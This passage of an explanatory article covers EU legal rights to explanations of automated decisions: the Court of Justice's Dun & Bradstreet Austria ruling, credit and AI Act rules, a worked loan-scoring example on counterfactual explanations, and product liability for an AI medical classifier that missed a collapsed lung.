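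CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the law required this much disclosure. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce.

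### What the agency has to explain

The Court ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it gave them. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. The explanation is meant to let her use her other GDPR rights, including the rights to give her point of view and contest the decision. The agency cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated. Sarah Meredith was told that she would not understand the UK liver score, which is hard to reconcile with this ruling, although the judgment does not bind British courts.

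The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just hand over a complex formula or a description of every step. A company still has to explain a readable model, and it may keep using an opaque one if it can explain its decisions in some other way. The Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

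A company can no longer withhold information just by calling its formula a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret conflicts with the GDPR. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the Vienna expert wanted for comparison. CK may therefore have to rely on a judge or an official to check that the explanation is true. This check matters in her case because the score she received did not fit the refusal. The Court ruled that if the agency had used a different profile to assess her, it must explain the difference.

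### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives this right only for decisions based "solely" on automated processing that significantly affect a person. CK's agency could have replied that it only calculated a score and that the phone company made the decision. The Court had already addressed this argument in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter or end a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without this ruling, an applicant might have had to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know the formula, while the agency that knew it had no duty to explain the score to her.

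The word "solely" still leaves gaps in the rule. In Amsterdam, an employee was supposed to check each application that Smart Check flagged. If the employee really checked them, a flag was probably not a decision in this sense, and an applicant could not have demanded an explanation under this rule. If the employee nearly always followed the model, the SCHUFA ruling might help the applicant, but she would first have to find out how often the employee did so.

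Two newer laws avoid the word:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with significant effects | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant harmful effects |
| Who explains | The organisation that controls the data, such as a credit agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
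| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

The Consumer Credit Directive also lets applicants give their own view, request a review of the decision and ask for a person to intervene, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The directive probably would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone subscription is not a credit agreement.

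The starting date of Article 86 is less certain. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The postponement covers systems that assess creditworthiness (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and the amendment postponed only some obligations and categories of system (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*), so Article 86 may formally already apply. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027, so a refused applicant probably cannot rely on it before then.

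Even then, Article 86 may add little for borrowers, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the credit directive displaces it entirely. That conclusion may be too strong, since another law displaces Article 86 only "to the extent" that it provides the same right, and a lender might still have to explain something under Article 86 that the directive leaves out.

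Article 86 doesn't cover most patients either. It applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, whereas AI built into regulated products such as medical devices comes under Annex I. If a classifier missed a patient's collapsed lung, the patient would usually have to rely on liability law.

### A wrongly recorded income

An invented example shows what an applicant could learn from different explanations. A lender scores applicants with a short formula and approves those with at least 60 points:

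$$\text{score} = 20 \times \text{monthly income in thousands of euros} - 10 \times \text{missed payments} + 2 \times \text{years at address}$$

A woman earns €3,200 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for four years. She should score 64 − 10 + 8 = 62 and get the loan. But a clerk swapped two digits and recorded her income as €2,300, so she scores 46 − 10 + 8 = 44 and the lender refuses her.

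She is 16 points short. At 20 points per €1,000, another €800 a month would have been enough, and so would another eight years at her address. Either could serve as a counterfactual explanation.

A list of influential inputs compares the woman with an average applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,800, has missed 0.5 payments and has lived at the same address for six years, which gives a score of 63. The woman's recorded income then accounts for 20 × (2.3 − 2.8) = −10 points, her missed payment for −5 and her time at her address for −4, which add up to the full difference between 63 and her score of 44.

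| What the lender gives her | Could she find the error? |
|---|---|
| "We would have approved you with €800 more a month" | No, she would think she needs €4,000 |
| "We would have approved you with an income of €3,100" | Yes, because she already earns more |
| "We would have approved you after 12 years at your address" | No |
| Income −10, missed payment −5, address −4 | Only if she knows that her real income is above average |
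| The formula | Yes, if she works out her own score |
| A copy of the data the lender used | Yes |

Every explanation in the table correctly describes what the lender's formula did with the recorded data. The two counterfactuals about income contain the same information, but only one would lead her to the error. The variation the Court of Justice described could take either form.

The formula would let her check the lender's decision, a benefit that the judgment somewhat undervalues. If she calculates 62 points and the lender has refused her, something must be wrong. The Vienna expert's list would have let CK do the same kind of check. However, Górski reports that courts in several EU countries have weighed business interests against transparency and decided that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores.

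Her simplest remedy is to request a copy of her data. The Court of Justice noted that people can check their data under the general right of access in Article 15, separately from the right to an explanation. The GDPR also entitles them to have errors corrected. The credit directive requires lenders to assess applicants using "relevant and accurate information", so a lender that refused to correct its record of her income would struggle to justify the refusal.

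Counterfactuals can mislead in another way when the model is opaque. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who tries to follow a counterfactual. If the model's boundary between approval and refusal is complex, someone who earns more than the stated income may still be refused. This can't happen with the formula above, because extra income always adds points.

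### Whether explanations can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine this question mathematically. They distinguish recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision, from showing that the original decision was mistaken. Most research has focused on recourse. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt so they can reapply is accepting that the refusal was right.

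Someone who thinks the refusal was wrong usually hopes that an explanation will clash with common sense. Suppose an opaque model refuses a man who earns €2,300, and a counterfactual shows that it would approve him at €2,310. He may object that ten euros should make no difference. If he is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at €2,310. Any rule with a cut-off also treats some nearly identical people differently, sometimes for a good reason, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

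LIME has a similar limit. It runs the model on many inputs close to the applicant's and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would raise his estimated chance of repaying. That seems backwards, which suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near his case. But the error might only shift his estimated chance from 30% to 35% when the bank requires 80%, so the refusal would be right either way. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with a person's common sense, the conflict reveals, at best, an error somewhere near that person's case, even if the common sense is correct. They reach the same conclusion for Anchors, a method that finds a few facts that are enough to settle the model's decision in most similar cases.

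They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** The woman in the example proves that she earns €3,200, and the lender's own model approves her at that income. To show this with an opaque model, she would need to be able to enter different values and see the results.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose a bank could have chosen any of 100 equally accurate models, of which 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. If she deserves a refusal, 40 models are wrong about her, and if she deserves approval, 60 are. At least 40% are therefore wrong.
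- **New evidence.** An applicant might have a signed contract for a better job, which the model does not take into account.

The argument from disagreement is the weakest of these. It shows that the bank's choice of model mattered a great deal to her, but not that the 60 models refusing her are wrong. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review her case. The argument also gives Rudin's Rashomon set a new use, since the existence of many equally accurate models now helps the applicant instead of the developer.

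Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have rights to all this evidence under the GDPR. The judgment in CK's case supports them on access to the data, but it does not mention a right to experiment with the model or to learn how many other models would have given a different result. Companies would probably object to such rights because of the cost and the risk of revealing how their models work.

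Górski reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they let a company comply with the law on paper without giving the customer anything she can use. He cites earlier studies, some of them his own, in which even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME and similar methods. He would instead require a justification that gives the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them. He observes that we expect judges to give reasons for their decisions, not a description of their neural activity.

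In the credit example, a justification letter stating that the lender refused the loan because of an income of €2,300 would expose the error at once. But a company could write a convincing justification that has little to do with how its model decided, which is also Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanations. Górski suggests that language models could draft these letters, with added logical rules to keep them accurate. Without a reliable check, that could make the problem worse, because people in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with wrong answers more often when a chatbot explained them. The Court's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" gives customers some protection.

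In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, the legal scholars and computer scientists Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area needs something different and that no current method fully provides it. The methods fell short mainly in how faithfully their explanations match the model and how well they indicate their own uncertainty. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles.

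### What a partial explanation is good for

An applicant often needs much less than evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, which is the standard the critics set. Under the credit directive she can ask for a review without proving anything, and an explanation may tell her what to ask about. A list with income at the top would give the woman in the example a reason to check her recorded income first. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error nearby can be a starting point for a challenge. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) goes further and concludes from a review of legal requirements that people need explanations of both the whole system and their own case to challenge decisions effectively.

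Explanations can also expose unlawful reasons. The Vienna expert expected CK's score to be based on data that included her date of birth, address and sex. If a list of influences showed that a woman's sex had lowered her score, she could object to that whether or not she would have paid her bills. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections aside, so their proofs do not count against this use of explanations. But a list can miss discrimination that works through other inputs, as it did in Amsterdam, where nationality was not an input.

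The reply is right that a partial explanation is better than none, provided the person can act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets the same condition, crediting Edwards and Veale with the point that an accurate attribution is not meaningful to someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object. Companies could meet this condition cheaply by printing the recorded value next to each influence. "Income (€2,300): −10" would have given the woman in the example enough to act on.

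### When a product causes injury

These rights give a person little information about other people's cases, such as how often a system fails for patients like her, but a lawsuit can provide it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. It covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

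The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of a refused loan. The GDPR has its own right to compensation, which CK could try to use. The directive also allows other claims under national law, such as those based on a contract or an operator's fault (European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024)).

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. When the model is opaque, the manufacturer usually holds the evidence of the defect. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect confidential information, and the manufacturer can in turn request evidence from the claimant, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* summarizes. The law firm CMS adds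 that the manufacturer may have to prepare a summary that the claimant can understand, which until now independent experts mostly did. This could prevent a company from giving claimants only millions of lines of logs that they can't interpret.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, listed in Chambers' *Defective by Design*:

- The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence.
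- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

A court can also presume that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. It also presumes a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal role is likely (Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive*). The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

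The rule on undisclosed evidence might have mattered in a case like the Tesla litigation, where the company failed to find data it had received. According to CMS's quotation of the directive, the rule applies when a defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence", which on its face covers careless failures as well as refusals. But the claimant still has to convince the court that the evidence exists, as the plaintiffs' experts did in Florida.

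### From a failure rate to one patient's injury

The presumption for complex products could help the patient whose collapsed lung a classifier missed. Suppose her hospital's classifier relies on the chest-drain shortcut, like network B in the earlier example, and finds only 20 of 100 collapsed lungs without a drain. A comparable classifier, like network A, finds 80.

The hospital's classifier misses 80 of these patients and the better one misses 20. Even if those 20 are all among the 80, the better classifier finds the other 60, so at least 75% of the patients the hospital's classifier missed would have had a correct result. Nobody can say for certain whether this patient would have, just as nobody could say whether the GPT-4o update caused one particular answer. Under the directive, she might not need to prove it. The directive sets no percentage for "likely", but 75% would strongly support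 the claim that the shortcut caused the missed finding.

She would still have to show that the missed finding caused her injury. If a doctor also read the X-ray and saw the collapse, the classifier's mistake may have changed nothing. The manufacturer could also argue that the better classifier raises far more false alarms and that its own product was as safe as anyone could expect.

Her case depends on separate test results for patients with and without drains. If the manufacturer has them, a court can order it to disclose them. Many developers have never tested these groups separately, and it is less clear whether a court could make a manufacturer run a new test. Her experts could run the test themselves if they got a working copy of the classifier and enough labelled X-rays.

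### Who holds the records

The evidence in such a case is usually spread across several organisations:

| Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| Training images, labels and test results | The classifier's developer |
| Data used to pretrain the underlying model | Another developer, if the classifier builds on an existing model |
| Software version, alert threshold and log of outputs | The hospital, the software supplier or both |
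| The X-ray, the doctor's notes and what happened to the patient | The hospital |

The directive lets a claimant request evidence "at the disposal of the manufacturer", according to the European Parliament's summary. If she sues only the classifier's developer, the developer may truthfully reply that it does not know which threshold the hospital chose. Górski describes the same problem in credit scoring, where several firms may share the work and none knows how the system operates outside its own part, sometimes because the others keep their methods secret. The SCHUFA ruling at least makes the agency that calculated a score responsible for explaining it.

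Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a classifier on its own initiative could therefore face the claim as its manufacturer, though using the product would not be enough. Training a model on local patients' data with the supplier's tools, as hospitals can with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, would probably remain within the manufacturer's control.

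The patient can get at least part of the hospital's evidence without suing anyone. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data, including medical records, so she can ask for her X-ray and any result the classifier recorded about her. An expert could use these to show that the collapse was visible and that the classifier missed it. That may make her claim plausible enough for the court to order the developer to disclose the rest.
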